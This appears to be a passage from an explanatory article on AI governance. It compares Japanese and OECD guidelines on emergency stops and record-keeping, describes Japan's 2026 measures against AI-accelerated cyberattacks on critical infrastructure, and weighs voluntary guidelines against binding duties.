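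In April 2024, the communications and economy ministries merged them with a third set into the AI Guidelines for Business, which they updated to version 1.1 in March 2025. The guidelines, which are still voluntary, address developers, providers and business users separately. They recommend logging things such as training, inputs and outputs as far as is reasonable. This division helps the robot company because the software maker, the fleet operator and a pharmacy that sends out medicines have different tasks in an emergency.

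The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 adopted principles based on them a month later. Japan had asked for international talks in 2016. The OECD principles address many of the same topics as Japan's proposals but do not include every Japanese idea.

| Text | Stopping and repair | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese draft, 2016 | Emergency stop; limits on network access | Ways to record and check what the system does |
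| Japanese guidelines, 2017 | Monitoring, shutdown, disconnection, repair | Inputs and outputs that people can verify |
| OECD principles, 2019 | Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk | Traceable data, processes and decisions |
| OECD revision, 2024 | People can override, repair or safely retire a harmful system | Traceability remains |

None of the OECD principles is specifically about connections between AI systems, and none mentions disconnecting a system from a network. The ability to override and repair systems was added only in 2024. Japan clearly helped put the subject on the agenda, but similar wording is weak evidence that Japan influenced any one principle, since many governments, companies and researchers were making similar proposals by 2019.

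### Advanced AI and critical networks in 2026

In spring 2026, these general recommendations became urgent for Japanese officials because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On 8 May, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Holding of the "Study Group on Measures Against Sophisticated and Complex Cyberattacks"* (2026) announced that experts would examine what telecommunications carriers and others should do. Ten days later, the government adopted a package of measures for 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine. Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the government will collect and analyse information for the operators and help train specialists.

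On 21 May, Japan's communications ministry met representatives of telecommunications carriers, commercial broadcasters, the public broadcaster NHK, Japan Post and the country's governors. The minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, called on them to do more to prevent service disruptions and leaks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures*. The ministry confirmed its plans for closer cooperation, but the article mentions no new legal duty.

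In a more specific joint alert on 18 May, the National Cybersecurity Office and its partners asked operators to keep backups, monitor their systems, control access and report incidents or early signs of them. They also expected AI to shorten the time between the discovery of a weakness and the first attack that uses it. Operators should therefore decide in advance who weighs the risk of a quick repair against the risk of interrupting the service. The alert consists of requests, but officials said they would check whether operators were following them.

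In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries published similarly cautious principles for using AI, including agents, in the technology that controls physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. They advised operators to keep people responsible for safety, ensure the equipment can keep running safely if the AI fails, and not let language models make safety decisions. Under these principles, an agent could collect evidence to help an engineer decide whether to reconnect a power station, but could not make that decision alone.

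### Voluntary guidelines or binding duties

The main argument for voluntary guidelines is that AI changes faster than law. According to 日本時事新聞, members of the ministry's telecommunications panel warned that technical standards can quickly become outdated, so a company could meet every standard and still be unsafe. Guidelines are also easier for many countries to agree on, and they let a small company choose a cheaper method that works equally well.

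The argument for binding duties is that a company does not bear all the harm it causes. In the robot example, stopping the fleet cost €30,000 and could prevent €3 million of harm, so it was worthwhile if the probability of that harm was above 1%. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the harm, or €300,000, it will wait until the probability reaches 10%. Pedestrians bear most of the additional risk. A careful company may also lose customers to a competitor that saves money on backups and separate stop circuits.

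Japan seems to be moving towards binding duties for its largest telecommunications companies. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ministry set up the panel after large data leaks in the industry and expects its final report around summer 2027. Under the secretariat's draft of November 2026, regulation would ensure that large operators take security measures, while smaller ones would get support. The secretariat phrased these proposals as questions, so they are not yet decisions.

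Not all companies oppose such rules. Rakuten Mobile asked the government to require AI-based security tests of important products before release, or to create a certificate for them. This would help the company as a buyer, because a single carrier has little power to make a foreign supplier test its software. It also warned that any new duties would need careful thought about their purpose, level of detail and fit with existing guidelines.

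The EU's AI Act already requires two steps of the response sequence. High-risk AI systems must log events automatically, and their makers must enable people to interrupt the systems, for example with a stop button. The robot company would also need to give its duty manager the authority to press the button and a way to deliver urgent medicines afterwards.

Binding rules probably work best when they require results that stay desirable as the technology changes. A rule that every delivery robot must brake within two seconds of losing its connection would make sense for any software, whereas a rule prescribing one security program could soon be out of date. A duty to report incidents is also hard to replace with voluntary reporting, because the company that reports first may suffer for it while others benefit from the warning. But if every report is used as evidence for a penalty, companies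 have a reason to record less. Some members of the Japanese panel therefore wanted accident investigations to aim at preventing a repeat and to be separate from decisions about blame.
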